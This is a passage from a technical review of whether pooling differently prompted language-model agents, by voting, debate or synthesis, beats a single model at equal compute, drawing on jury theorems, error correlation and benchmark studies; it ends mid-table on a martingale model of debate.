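# Debate and Persona Ensembles of Language Models: Does Pooling Differently Framed Agents Beat a Single Model?

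## How agents are pooled, and when a vote beats one voter

A language model is a program that continues a text one short piece (a token) at a time. It usually picks each token partly at random, so two runs on the same question can give different answers. Developers make use of this by running a model several times and combining the results. In a persona ensemble, each run also gets its own instructions, such as to answer as a physicist, to answer as a sceptic, or to work backwards from the goal. In multi-agent debate, each run receives the others' answers and revises its own before the results are combined.

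Statisticians have long combined the predictions of several imperfect models, and political theorists have argued since the eighteenth century about when a crowd judges better than one person. In both fields, the benefit of pooling depends on the models or people making different mistakes. Copies of one language model start with the same knowledge and blind spots, and a line such as "you are a tax lawyer" may not change which questions they get wrong. Eight runs also use roughly eight times the computation of one, and the same computation could go to the plain model without personas.

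### From a prompt to a pooled answer

The prompt is all the text that a model receives: the question, plus any instructions and worked examples. The sampling temperature controls how randomly the model chooses tokens. At temperature zero, the model always takes the most likely token (greedy decoding), and repeated runs are nearly identical. At 0.7 or 1.0, it sometimes picks less likely tokens, and whole lines of reasoning diverge between runs. An agent is one run of a model under its own instructions, whose output is later combined with that of other agents. A persona is an identity or style that the prompt assigns. Framing is a broader term for any deliberate difference between agents' instructions, whether in persona, solving strategy, checking criterion or wording.

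Suppose a town council wants to know whether a planned swimming pool will cover its running costs in the first year. It puts the question to three copies of one model, each told to answer in a different role. The municipal accountant says no, because tickets would pay for only half of the heating and wages. The manager of a similar pool says yes, counting on income from swimming lessons. The sceptic about public building projects says no, because openings are often delayed. A merge rule must then combine the three answers into one.

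Under a majority vote the answer is no. Under a threshold vote the council fixes in advance how many agents must agree, and might require three yeses before it builds. If each agent gives a probability instead (30%, 70% and 20%, say), the council can take the average, 40%. A judge, usually another model call, can also pick one of the three answers unchanged. In a written synthesis, another call reads all three answers and writes a new one, such as "no, unless lessons fill the off-peak hours". Mixture-of-agents systems use synthesis to combine answers proposed by several models or samples. Votes and judges can only return an answer that some agent gave, but a synthesis can differ from all of them, so it can be right when every agent is wrong, or the reverse.

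The best rule depends on which mistake is worse. *Measuring Public Participation in Local Government* (2026) compared rules for identifying members of the public among the speakers at city council meetings. Labelling a speaker "public" only when two classifiers agreed gave the highest precision, and 93.0% of the speakers with that label were members of the public. Accepting the label from either of two classifiers gave the highest recall, and found 85.4% of the public speakers. A majority vote best balanced precision and recall. Requiring agreement raises precision because it filters out false alarms that only one classifier raises. If each classifier independently raises a false alarm in 10% of cases, both do so in only 1%.

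A rule that picks among the agents' answers can be right only on questions where at least one agent is right. The share of such questions is the coverage, and coverage minus the rule's accuracy is the selection loss. In *Model Capability Dominates*, Nitarach (2026) reports results for the open model gpt-oss-120b on 50 olympiad-level mathematics problems. With a vote over eight attempts per problem, the system solved 39.3 problems on average over 21 runs, and 42 in the best run. The competition's organisers found that the model reached the right answer at least once in twenty attempts on about 45.5 problems. That is about six more than the average run solved. (Nitarach gives six as the gap from the best run, but that gap is only 3.5.) Some of the difference comes from comparing twenty attempts with eight, so the selection loss itself is smaller. Coverage means very little on yes-or-no questions,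 because whenever two agents disagree, one of them must be right.

### What "a single model" can mean

Reports that a team of agents beats "a single model" use that phrase for at least three different baselines. The weakest is one answer from one run. Beating it with a team of eight agents shows that eight runs are better than one, which few people doubt, but not whether the personas helped.

A stronger baseline is to sample the same number of answers from one unchanged prompt and put them to a vote. This is self-consistency, which Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) introduced at Google in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*. The prompt contains worked examples that spell out their reasoning, so that the model also reasons in writing before it answers. The model generates many solutions at a temperature above zero, and a script discards the reasoning and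 returns the most common final answer. One of their examples asks for the distance between two stops on a 60-mile bike trip, the first after 20 miles and the second 15 miles before the end. The greedy solution subtracted 20 from 60, forgot the second stop and gave 40. Two sampled solutions reached the correct answer, 25, by different routes. The method relies on the hypothesis that correct reasoning tends to lead to the same answer even when the steps differ, while mistakes tend to lead to different answers.

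On GSM8K, a set of school math word problems, Google's PaLM model with 540 billion parameters scored 56.5% with one greedy answer and 74.4% with a vote over 40 samples, a gain of 17.9 points. The comparison was not at equal budget, since the vote used forty answers against one. Wang and colleagues advise starting with five or ten samples, which in most cases bring most of the gain. The other main gains in their 2022 paper, with PaLM or GPT-3, ranged from 3.9 points on a set of science questions to 12.2 on a set of algebra word problems. Weighting each vote by the probability the model assigned to the solution did not help (74.1% on GSM8K). Accuracy was higher when a larger share of samples agreed on the winning answer, so that share gives a rough measure of confidence. *Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases* (Hu, Shen and Lakshmipathi, 2026) reports 90.7% on 150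 GSM8K problems from single greedy answers of Ministral 3 8B, a model with about a seventieth of PaLM's parameters. That score leaves at most 9.3 points for a vote to add.

The last alternative to compare with pooling is one longer chain of reasoning. Many recent models write out their reasoning before answering, and a developer can extend it by suppressing the marker that ends the thinking and appending a word such as "wait". *Diversity-Enhanced Reasoning for Subjective Questions* (Wang, Fan and colleagues, 2025) tested this on a model with seven billion parameters. Accuracy mostly peaked at around three extensions, then levelled off or fell. Reasoning for three times the usual length raised accuracy from 62.5% to 80.8% on a set of ambiguous questions about social groups, but only from 80.5% to 82.1% on GSM8K. In the paper's pilot study, the appended text was an instruction to keep thinking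 from the standpoint of a named role. A single chain can therefore reason as several personas in turn and even take a vote among them at the end.

A vote and a longer single chain are fair comparisons for a team of agents because both can use as many tokens as the team. Equal token counts don't mean equal running time, however, since eight short answers can be generated in parallel while one long chain must be generated in sequence. Hu and colleagues capped every method at 960 generated tokens per question, whether it was one greedy chain, a vote over three samples of up to 320 tokens each, or a debate in seven calls. The vote narrowly beat the single chain in three of four comparisons. With Llama 3.1 8B, it scored 40.3% against 39.7% on MuSiQue, whose questions require chaining several facts, and 83.3% against 81.3% on GSM8K. With Ministral, it won by 49.0% to 48.3% on MuSiQue but lost on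 GSM8K, scoring 74.7% against 90.7% for the single greedy answer. Of the 150 Ministral answers on GSM8K, 27 went from right to wrong under the vote and three went from wrong to right. Hu and colleagues suspect that a temperature of 0.7 was too high for this model's arithmetic. If so, sampling made the individual answers so much worse that a vote over three could not match one greedy answer.

Actual token use can also differ from the ceiling. On MuSiQue, the median vote used between 26 and 117 tokens, depending on the model, and the median debate used between 422 and 518. Where debate did better in that study, the extra tokens could be the reason.

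### The jury arithmetic

The reason to expect a vote to help comes from the first jury theorem, which the Marquis de Condorcet proved in 1785. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) states the theorem for a group choosing between two options, one of them correct. If each voter is right with the same probability p, greater than one half, and the voters' successes are statistically independent, then the probability that the majority is right rises as the group grows from one odd size to the next, and it approaches certainty.

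If nine independent voters are each right 60% of the time, at least five of them are right, and so the majority is right, about 73% of the time. If each is right 55% of the time, that falls to about 62%. Voters whose accuracy is only slightly above one half have to be pooled in much larger numbers. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Jury Theorems*, a majority first exceeds 80% accuracy with 17 voters at 60%, 71 voters at 55%, and 1,771 voters at 51%. When each voter's accuracy is below one half, adding voters makes the majority less accurate. Nine voters who are each right 30% of the time produce a correct majority in about 10% of cases.

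Condorcet's jury theorem assumes that voters err independently, and language models violate that assumption. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy stresses that voters who never speak to each other can still make the same mistakes, because common causes such as misleading evidence, shared concepts or a noisy room affect them all. Samples from one model under one prompt share nearly all such causes. On any particular question they behave like independent tosses of a biased coin, but the bias changes from question to question.

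Suppose a model is right 80% of the time on 60% of the questions, and 30% of the time on the other 40%. A single answer scores 0.6 × 80% + 0.4 × 30% = 60%, the same as each of Condorcet's voters above. Taking nine votes raises accuracy on the easier questions from 80% to 98% but lowers it on the harder ones from 30% to 10%, because voting makes the model's usual answer more likely to win even when that answer is wrong. The overall score is about 63%, compared with 73% for nine independent voters.

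| Votes | Independent voters, each right 60% of the time | One model, right 80% of the time on 60% of questions and 30% on the rest |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60.0% | 60.0% |
| 3 | 64.8% | 62.4% |
| 5 | 68.3% | 63.0% |
| 9 | 73.3% | 62.8% |
| 25 | 84.6% | 60.7% |
| No limit | 100% | 60.0% |

The right-hand column peaks at about five votes and then falls back to the score of a single answer. *Are More LLM Calls All You Need?* (2024) found that accuracy in real systems can also rise and then fall as the number of calls grows, and attributed this to the mix of easy and hard questions within a task. Even a unanimous answer can be wrong. In experiments by Hu and colleagues, all three samples from Llama agreed on 127 of the 300 MuSiQue questions, but the agreed answer was right on only 52% of those 127.

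Voting works better on questions with many possible answers, because the right answer only has to be more common than any single wrong one and doesn't need a majority. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) points out that a model that is right only 30% of the time can still win if its wrong answers are spread out. If it makes seven different mistakes 10% of the time each, a large enough vote settles on the right answer, but if it makes one mistake 40% of the time, the vote settles on that mistake. This lower threshold is probably part of why self-consistency did so well on arithmetic, where there are many ways to be wrong.

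### Error correlation and effective votes

Error correlation, written r, measures how strongly two agents tend to be wrong on the same questions. It is 0 when one agent's errors carry no information about the other's, and 1 when both always fail together. To see what it does to a vote, count the correct votes among N agents who are each right with probability p. If the agents are independent, the variance of that count is N × p(1−p). If every pair has correlation r, *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) gives it as N × p(1−p) × (1+(N−1)r). The share of correct votes then fluctuates exactly as much as it would among a smaller number of independent voters, namely

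effective votes = N / (1 + (N−1)r).

Eight votes at r = 0.3 count as 8/3.1, or about 2.6, independent votes. As N grows, this number approaches but never exceeds 1/r. In an example from *Odds Law* (2026), a thousand voters at r = 0.1 count as about ten. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), which analyzes model judges, notes that negative correlation, where one agent tends to be right when another is wrong, lowers the variance instead.

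Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, credits the formula to the survey statistician Leslie Kish and applied it to nine models from seven developers. The models judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and the majority label of 100 human annotators counted as correct. The mean error correlation was 0.391, which makes nine votes worth about 2.2. The panel scored 72.0%. Independent voters with the same individual error patterns would have scored about 94%, and the best single model scored 71.8%. When all nine agreed they were right 90.9% of the time, against 99.99% under independence. Cleverer merge rules, which weight the models by their accuracy or by estimated error rates, recovered at most 11% of the shortfall, even with access to the correct labels. (Human annotators were often split on these sentences, so "wrong" here sometimes means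 siding with a minority of people.)

The number of effective votes measures variance, not accuracy. In the example with easier and harder questions, r is the variance of the model's accuracy across questions divided by p(1−p), which is 0.06/0.24 = 0.25. Nine votes then equal three effective votes, and an unlimited number equals four, yet accuracy falls from 62.8% with nine votes to 60% with an unlimited number. A model that is right 95% of the time on half the questions and 55% of the time on the other half has a correlation nearly as high, about 0.21. Its votes can never equal more than about 4.7 independent ones, but a large enough vote gets every question right. *Odds Law* proves the general rule that, with unlimited votes, the error of the majority equals the share of cases in which the individual voter is right less than half the time. Correlation that never lowers the voters' accuracy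 below one half only increases the number of votes needed.

Converting effective votes into an accuracy requires a further assumption. *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* assumes that the vote count follows a normal curve. For the first model above, with four effective votes at 60%, this predicts 66%, but the true limit is 60%. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) uses a different model of shared causes and fits it to correlations between open-weight models from different developers. If a single agent is wrong on 20% of questions, a committee of unlimited size would still be wrong on between 4% and 18% (21% to 90% of the single agent's error), depending on the pair of models behind the estimate.

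### Averaging numbers

For numerical answers there is an exact result, which needs no assumption about independence. It comes from Krogh and Vedelsby, in *Neural Network Ensembles, Cross Validation, and Active Learning*, who were studying committees of small neural networks. Let y be the true value, v one agent's estimate and m the average of all the estimates. Split each agent's error into two parts:

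v − y = (v − m) + (m − y).

Square both sides and average over the agents. The squares give the average of (v − m)², which is the spread of the estimates around their own mean, and (m − y)², the squared error of the average. The cross term, 2(v − m)(m − y), drops out, because the deviations from a mean sum to zero. Rearranged, this gives

error of the average = average error − spread.

In the swimming pool example, the three agents might estimate first-year visits at 90, 108 and 117 thousand when the true figure is 100 thousand. In units of thousands, their squared errors are 100, 64 and 289, which average 151. The mean estimate is 105, and the average squared distance of the estimates from it is (225 + 9 + 144)/3 = 126. The squared error of the mean estimate is therefore 151 − 126 = 25, lower than any single agent's.

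If the agents instead answer 110, 115 and 120, their average squared error is about 242, the spread is only about 17, and the average of their estimates, 115, has a squared error of 225. All three agents overestimate, and averaging cannot remove an error they share. The identity guarantees that the average does at least as well as the typical member, but not that it does as well as the best member. Here the agent who answered 110 did better than the average, with a squared error of 100. Kohli draws the same distinction for votes. Earlier work had shown panels beating the average judge, but Kohli's panel failed to beat the best judge by any meaningful margin. The identity also applies to squared errors of real-valued estimates, and does not carry over directly to votes between options.

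### What a different framing can gain or lose

Krogh and Vedelsby concluded from the identity that increasing disagreement among the members improves an ensemble, provided that their individual errors do not grow. This condition is hard to meet with language models, because an instruction that makes an agent answer differently may also make it less accurate.

The case for mixing two framings is strongest when each is strong where the other is weak. In a hypothetical example, one prompt is right 80% of the time on half of the questions and 30% on the other half, and a second prompt has the reverse pattern. Each is right 55% of the time overall. Nine votes from either prompt alone score 54%, slightly worse than a single answer, because voting lowers accuracy on the weak half by more than it raises it on the strong half. Five votes from one prompt and four from the other score about 64%. Since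 the prompts are equally accurate overall, all of the gain comes from their failing on different questions.

Framing agents differently can also make each one less accurate, which can cancel the benefit of independence. The model in the table, which is right 60% of the time, scored 62.8% with nine votes from one prompt. If different framings made the nine agents completely independent, which no experiment above comes close to achieving, and each agent stayed at 60% on every question, the vote would reach 73.3%. But if the unfamiliar roles lowered each agent's accuracy to 55%, the vote would reach only 62.1%, slightly below the single-prompt result. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the same tradeoff in human committees, where adding a less competent member lowers the average competence but helps the others' errors cancel out, and either effect can be larger.

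The 2022 paper on self-consistency includes a small test of this kind, with different sets of worked examples in place of personas. PaLM scored 56.5% on GSM8K with one greedy answer. When Wang and colleagues took a majority vote over 40 greedy answers, each from a different prompt set, the score rose to 58.9%. A vote over 40 samples from a single prompt scored 74.4%, and combining sampling with different prompt sets scored 75.4%. Shuffling the order of the examples while sampling scored 73.8%, slightly worse than sampling alone. Random sampling supplied most of the useful variety without giving any agent a worse prompt.

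## Copies of one model debating, tested against voting at equal budget

When every agent is a copy of one model with the same instructions, any advantage of debate over voting must come from the agents reading one another's responses. Most experiments on this question use the protocol from *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2023) or a close variant.

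### The protocol and its first results

Several copies of a model, usually three, first answer a question separately. A script then sends each copy the question and the other copies' solutions, and asks it to answer again taking those solutions into account. All copies revise at once, so each receives only what the others wrote in the previous round. After a fixed number of rounds, the script takes the most common final answer. No copy is assigned a side to defend, so the procedure is closer to comparing answers than to a debate.

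In one problem from the 2023 paper, a treasure chest holds 175 diamonds, 35 fewer rubies than diamonds, and twice as many emeralds as rubies. The total is 175 + 140 + 280 = 595. Suppose the first agent answers 595, the second doubles the diamonds instead of the rubies and gets 665, and the third leaves out the diamonds and gets 420. A vote would be a three-way tie. In the next round, the second agent reads two solutions with 280 emeralds, checks the wording and corrects its count. The third sees that both of the other totals include diamonds and adds them. All three now answer 595. Debate can also spread errors. If two agents had doubled the diamonds, the one with the right answer would have read two matching solutions that contradicted its own, and might have switched to 665.

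Du and colleagues ran the protocol on ChatGPT. Compared with a single answer, debate raised accuracy from 77% to 85% on GSM8K, from 67% to about 82% on arithmetic expressions, and from 64% to 71% on MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exam questions from many subjects. The GSM8K figures come from 100 problems, so each has a standard error of about four points. On GSM8K, a vote over the three agents' first answers scored 81% with fewer answers than the debate used. Half of the eight-point gain therefore came before the agents read each other's work.

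### Giving the vote as many answers as the debate

In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment on all 1,319 GSM8K test problems, using the same prompts and a version of GPT-3.5. They then ran self-consistency with as many generated answers as the debate used.

| Answers generated | Vote | Debate among three agents |
|---|---|---|
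| 1 | 76.7% (single answer) | – |
| 3 | 82.5% | – |
| 6 | 85.3% | 83.2% (one round of revision) |
| 9 | 88.2% | 83.0% (two rounds of revision) |

Adding six samples to the first three answers raised the vote's score by 5.7 points, while adding six revisions to the first three raised the debate's score by half a point. With this many problems, chance alone could produce a gap of up to about 2.7 points between two scores, so the difference between voting and debate is inconclusive at six answers but not at nine.

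Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, asked how much of the gain from debate could be achieved just by voting on the agents' first answers. Five copies of a small model answered questions from seven datasets, then revised their answers for two, three or five rounds. Depending on the protocol, each agent read all the others' responses, each read only some of them, or a central agent gathered the responses and wrote the update.

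| Average over seven datasets | Qwen2.5 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Single answer | 72.1% | 62.0% |
| Vote over five first answers | 76.9% | 72.4% |
| Best debate (two rounds of revision) | 73.8% | 69.9% |
| The same protocol after five rounds | 70.5% | 67.5% |
| Central agent, two rounds | 65.5% | 60.9% |

Debate scored lower on average than voting, even though the two-round debates used fifteen answers and the vote used five. With Qwen, the whole gap comes from one dataset of 100 arithmetic expressions, on which the vote scored 99% and the best debate protocol 76%. On the other six datasets, the vote averaged 73.2% and debate 73.4%. With Llama, the vote still leads by about two points when the arithmetic dataset is excluded. Voting and debate nearly tied on the two datasets tried with a larger, 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. On one of these, GSM8K, the vote scored 94.3% and the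 best debate protocol 94.0%. Choi and colleagues explain the pattern with a mathematical model in which reading other agents' answers leaves an agent's expected accuracy unchanged.

Persona teams also debated and voted on two datasets, and debate scored slightly higher on one of them. On 272 professional medicine questions, four agents playing a doctor, a psychologist, a mathematician and a programmer scored 84.2% by debating and 82.4% by voting, a difference of five questions. Identical copies scored 80.5% by debating and 79.4% by voting. On GSM8K, a team of five personas scored 93.7% by voting, about the same as identical copies, and at most 89.0% by debating.

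### Other protocols and other settings

*Should we be going MAD?* (Smit, Grinsztajn and colleagues, 2023) compared seven strategies on seven sets of questions, mostly with GPT-3.5, and recorded the dollars spent and calls made. Even with every strategy at its best setting, debate came first alone on only one set, a test of tracking the pieces in a chess game (33%, against 32% for the runners-up). It tied with self-consistency on 50 counter-intuitive arithmetic questions. Medprompt, which votes over reasoned answers to reshuffled versions of a question, led on three sets. On 500 reading-comprehension questions, single answers cost $1.50 in total and scored up to 45%. A self-consistency vote cost $7.50 and scored 46%, and a three-round debate cost $12 and scored 43%.

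The accuracy of one debate method, Multi-Persona, depended heavily on its prompt. In this method, one agent answers, a second is told to oppose it, and a judge decides. It was at first the worst method on MedQA, a set of medical licensing questions. Smit and colleagues then told the opposing agent to agree with the first 90% of the time. Accuracy rose by about 15 points on a subset of 376 questions, and the method became the best of those tested on the full set. They chose the 90% figure using questions from the same set on which they reported that top result, which biases the result upward. The instruction also removes most of the opposition central to the method. On the counter-intuitive arithmetic, strong disagreement worked better instead.

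Users can't know the best settings for a new task in advance. To give a fairer picture of what they could expect, Smit and colleagues also chose each method's settings on similar datasets and tested them on the dataset left out. Self-consistency and Medprompt then did best on the medical datasets. On the general datasets, single agents beat every method except self-consistency and Multi-Persona.

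Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *If Multi-Agent Debate is the Answer, What is the Question?* (later renamed *Stop Overvaluing Multi-Agent Debate*), tested five debate methods with four models on nine benchmarks, at about six model calls per question. No method was significantly better than a single agent told to think step by step in more than 20% of the 36 combinations of model and benchmark. Changing the number of agents or rounds did not fix this, and the methods fell further behind self-consistency when both used a comparable number of calls or tokens.

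These experiments also help explain why earlier papers reported gains. GPT-4o-mini scored 65.3% on MMLU with a plain prompt that gave no step-by-step instructions. Du's protocol raised that to 74.7%, but a single agent reasoning step by step scored 80.7%. The debate methods beat the plain prompt in 34 of 45 comparisons with this model.

In Zhang and colleagues' results with GPT-4o-mini, Du's protocol beat the step-by-step agent on GSM8K (94.9% against 93.6%) and on MATH, a set of competition problems (75.4% against 72.9%), and tied with it on a third benchmark, although they write that it lost on all nine. Self-consistency had the highest score on five of the seven benchmarks that allow a vote, and debate methods led on the other two, MATH and a set of standardised exam questions. The remaining two benchmarks require computer programs, which are too rarely identical for an ordinary vote.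 On one of them, AgentVerse, a debate method that assigns roles as it goes, scored 85.6% against 78.0% for the single agent. Exchange between agents may be better suited to tasks whose answers can't be tallied than to exam questions, but few of these comparisons include such tasks.

Better protocols may also exist. *Multi-Agent Debate Strategies* (2026), a review of 141 studies, found that the field had settled by convention on one narrow design, in which every agent reads every other agent's full text and a vote decides the answer. In *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?* (2025), Chen, Niu and colleagues replaced competition and consensus-seeking with a collaborative protocol, which beat earlier debate protocols at tasks such as finding errors. Their agents were different models, though, so the result may not hold for copies of one model.

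### A second look without the other agents

In a debate, an agent revising its answer gets both another attempt at the question and other agents' solutions to read. *The Cost of Consensus* (Bertalanič and Fortuna, 2026) tested these separately. Ten copies of a small model answered each question three times. In the debate, each copy read shortened solutions from the other nine before its second and third answers. In the control, which the paper calls isolated self-correction, each copy received the same revision prompt with only its own previous answer. Both conditions ended in a vote. Another baseline gave one agent ten times the usual output limit and told it to work carefully and check the result.

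The questions came from difficult MMLU subjects, such as college physics and formal logic, and from GSM-Hard, which replaces the numbers in GSM8K problems with large, awkward ones. The table gives accuracy, with the tokens read and written per problem in brackets.

| Test and model | One short answer | One agent, tenfold limit | Ten agents revising alone | Ten agents debating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
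| GSM-Hard, Qwen2.5 7B | 25.6% (207) | 43.5% (630) | 61.0% (5,396) | 58.8% (18,240) |
| GSM-Hard, Ministral 3 8B | 24.7% (760) | 18.7% (1,543) | 48.3% (10,707) | 20.7% (23,816) |
| GSM-Hard, Llama 3.1 8B | 19.7% (252) | 40.0% (1,109) | 41.0% (5,335) | 39.3% (17,809) |
| MMLU subjects, Qwen2.5 7B | 57.3% (253) | 66.7% (619) | 66.7% (6,170) | 60.7% (17,401) |
| MMLU subjects, Ministral 3 8B | 53.7% (786) | 70.0% (1,536) | 65.3% (12,831) | 62.0% (28,631) |
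| MMLU subjects, Llama 3.1 8B | 46.0% (290) | 46.7% (1,408) | 47.7% (7,009) | 45.0% (18,723) |

Debate scored below isolated revision in all six rows and used between 2.2 and 3.4 times as many tokens. On GSM-Hard, Qwen scored 63.2% when agents saw solutions to unrelated problems and 58.8% when they saw solutions to the problem at hand. Bertalanič and Fortuna acknowledge that some useful arithmetic may have carried over from the unrelated solutions, but the result is still some evidence against the idea that agents benefit from checking each other's reasoning.

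Revising helped Qwen considerably, even without debate. After the first round, coverage, the highest accuracy any vote could reach, was 39.7%, but the same agents reached 61.0% after revising alone. Huang and colleagues had found the opposite when they asked a model to review its own work. After two rounds on GSM8K, GPT-3.5 fell from 75.9% to 74.7% and GPT-4 from 95.5% to 89.0%. The first prompt is a likely reason for the difference. Bertalanič and Fortuna asked for no more than four lines of working, so revising gave the model a second chance at calculations it had squeezed into too little space. Qwen's rise from 25.6% to 43.5% when a single agent had room to reason fits this explanation.

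Of the serious alternatives to debate in the table, that single agent used the fewest tokens, between 5% and 8% of debate's total with Ministral and Llama and even less with Qwen. It scored higher than debate in four of the six rows, though by less than a point in one of them. The main exception is Qwen on GSM-Hard, where debate led by 15 points but used 29 times as many tokens. Bertalanič and Fortuna summarise the single agent as comparable or better across all models, which overlooks this case. They did not test voting over several of the single agent's longer answers, which would have been the natural way to use the difference in tokens.

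Only Qwen's GSM-Hard scores come from a large sample (1,017 problems). The other rows use 100 questions, each run three times, and Llama's deficits under debate are small enough to be due to chance. Qwen's six-point deficit on the MMLU subjects is also less certain, because when the temperature was 0.7 instead of 0.4, isolated revision dropped to 60.0% and debate scored 61.7%. Ministral's drop on GSM-Hard is too large for these doubts to apply. In 96% of the cases that its agents solved alone but not in debate, at least one debater had started with the right answer. Many debaters gave up right answers after reading the others, and the paper identifies conformity as one cause.

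### The best result for debate and synthesis

The most favourable evidence comes from *Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency* (Wunderlich, Kaesberg and colleagues, 2026), which tested 34 configurations of four methods: self-consistency, debate, mixture-of-agents and self-refinement, in which a model repeatedly criticises and rewrites its own answer. The main experiments used Llama 3.1 70B on 1,000 questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. Every agent was the same model with the same role, so the methods differed only in how they organised the work. The largest budget was about 20 times that of a single step-by-step answer.

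A single answer scored 64.3%, and self-refinement did worse. Voting did best with ten samples, at 68.7%, and more samples made little difference. The best debate used four agents and two rounds and scored 70.0%. The best mixture-of-agents used sixteen model calls in four layers and scored 71.4%. A much smaller mixture-of-agents is perhaps more impressive, because it scored 70.1%, higher than the ten-sample vote, with only four calls: three to propose answers and one to synthesize them.

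It is hard to tell from the paper how much of these leads could be due to sampling error. Wunderlich and colleagues give a 95% margin of about three points either way for a single score on 1,000 questions, so the intervals of all three methods overlap. The leads could still be real, because every method answered the same questions and a paired comparison, which the paper doesn't report, would be more precise. If two methods differed in correctness on 10% of the questions, the margin on the gap between them would be about two points. Mixture-of-agents' 2.7-point lead over the vote would exceed that margin, but debate's 1.3-point lead would not. If they differed on 20%, the margin would be about 2.8 points, larger than either lead.

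Each headline score is the best of several configurations, which also slightly favours the multi-agent methods. Debate and mixture-of-agents have two settings to vary (agents and rounds, or models and layers), while self-consistency has one, so they have more chances of a lucky high score. However, mixture-of-agents was close to the best accuracy for its budget across many configurations, and some of the pattern recurred on BBH, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, and with an 8-billion-parameter Llama. The advantage of synthesis over voting is therefore probably real in this setting. The evidence for debate is weaker, and a tie with voting is about as plausible as a small win.

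Wunderlich and colleagues also sorted the questions by how often the model solved them in 20 single attempts. With 15 to 20 times the computation, accuracy rose from 94.4% to 96.6% on easy questions, from 53.0% to 61.5% on medium ones and from 8.4% to 17.4% on hard ones. Extra computation therefore improved accuracy more on the harder questions, but these figures average over all four methods, so they do not show whether debate uses it better than voting does.

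### More agents or more rounds

Du and colleagues reported that accuracy on arithmetic rose with more agents and with more rounds. Later experiments support the finding about agents more than the one about rounds. In the Göttingen study, debate improved up to four agents and declined beyond that. Extra rounds lowered accuracy with two agents and made no noticeable difference with more. On BBH and with the smaller Llama, extra rounds sometimes helped, but the highest debate score always came from a setup with two rounds, in which each agent answers once and revises once. Choi and colleagues saw accuracy rise from one agent to five, but average accuracy declined from the second round of revision to the fifth in every protocol where agents read each other's responses directly.

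Another agent adds a fresh sample to the vote, but another round of debate only revises the existing answers and makes them more alike. In Qwen's GSM-Hard debates, the average share of agents behind the most common answer rose from 58% in the first round to 84% in the third, compared with 73% when the agents revised alone. In terms of the jury arithmetic, the agents' errors become more correlated, so the final vote combines less independent information.

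Having each agent read more of the others doesn't seem to help either. Bertalanič and Fortuna let each Qwen agent read two, four or all nine of the others. Accuracy on GSM-Hard was 59.7%, 56.7% and 58.8%, respectively, while tokens per problem rose from about 8,300 to 18,200. A designer who still wants a debate can therefore cut its token use by more than half by having each agent read two others instead of nine.

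### What counts as an equal budget

Huang and colleagues matched the number of answers, Zhang and colleagues matched the number of calls, and Wunderlich and colleagues estimated running time. These measures of budget can differ sharply, because debaters process far more text than voters do. Each revision prompt contains several earlier solutions, which the model must process before answering.

A graphics processor can read a prompt's tokens together but must write tokens one at a time, loading the whole model from memory for each one. The formulas in the Göttingen study account for this. With the study's hardware figures and batches of 16 requests, writing one token takes about as long as reading 12.5. As an example, suppose a question has 150 tokens and every answer has 300, and compare a vote over ten samples with a debate in which four agents each answer and revise once.

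| Measure | Vote over ten samples | Four agents, two rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Answers | 10 | 8 |
| Tokens written | 3,000 | 2,400 |
| Tokens read and written | 4,500 | 8,400 |
| Estimated machine time, in written tokens | 3,120 | 2,880 |
| Answers generated one after another | 1 | 2 |

The debate uses slightly fewer answers and slightly less machine time than the vote, but nearly twice as many total tokens. A debate that wins by a point at equal machine time could therefore lose at equal tokens, because the vote would get almost twice as many samples. The extra samples would probably change little in the Göttingen study, where the vote had stopped improving at around ten. They would matter more on GSM8K, where Huang and colleagues' vote was still improving at nine.

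The same conversion makes debate look less wasteful in *The Cost of Consensus*. Qwen's debaters on GSM-Hard used 3.4 times as many tokens as the agents revising alone but generated only 4% more. On the Göttingen hardware assumptions, they would have needed about 1.4 times the machine time. Debate was still the worse choice there because it was also less accurate. For someone billed by the token, debate would be between 1.4 and 3.4 times as expensive if the provider charges less for input tokens than for output tokens.

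Output limits can also distort a comparison. When Bertalanič and Fortuna capped answers at 350 tokens on the MMLU subjects, Ministral scored 40.7% in debate and 67.0% revising alone. Reading the other solutions made its answers longer, and by the third round 82% of them hit the cap before stating a result, a far higher share than when it revised alone. With a cap of 1,024 tokens, the gap shrank from 26 points to three.

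Debate also adds waiting time, because a revision cannot start until the earlier answers are complete. Debating less often can reduce all of this overhead. *iMAD* (2025) reports that debate usually uses three to five times as many tokens as a single agent, and that in many cases the single agent's answer was already right or was wrong in a way that debate could not fix. It proposes starting a debate only when the first response suggests that one would help.

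## What the exchange of arguments changes in the debaters

Choi and colleagues use a mathematical model to explain why debating copies of one language model rarely beat a vote. The agents in it treat one another's answers as evidence and give every answer the same weight. An agent's chance of being right can then rise or fall in any one debate, but its expected value after a round equals its value before, which makes it a martingale.

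### The martingale argument

The model represents an agent's beliefs with a Dirichlet distribution, which works here like an urn of coloured balls. Each colour stands for a possible answer, and the agent gives that answer with a probability equal to the colour's share of the balls. After each round, the agent adds one ball for every answer it has read, including its own.

Suppose N agents start with identical urns of S balls, and a share p of the balls has the colour of the right answer. Each agent is right with probability p, so on average pN of the N new balls have the right colour. The urn already held pS of them. The expected share after the round is therefore

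(pS + pN) / (S + N) = p.

Since all the agents have added the same balls, their urns are still identical, and the calculation applies again to the next round.

Suppose three agents each have an urn with three balls for the right answer and two for a single wrong answer, so each agent is right 60% of the time.

| Right answers among the three | Probability | Each agent's belief in the right answer afterwards |
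|---|---|---|
| 3 | 21.6% | 6/8 = 75% |
| 2 | 43.2% | 5/8 = 62.5% |
| 1 | 28.8% | 4/8 = 50% |
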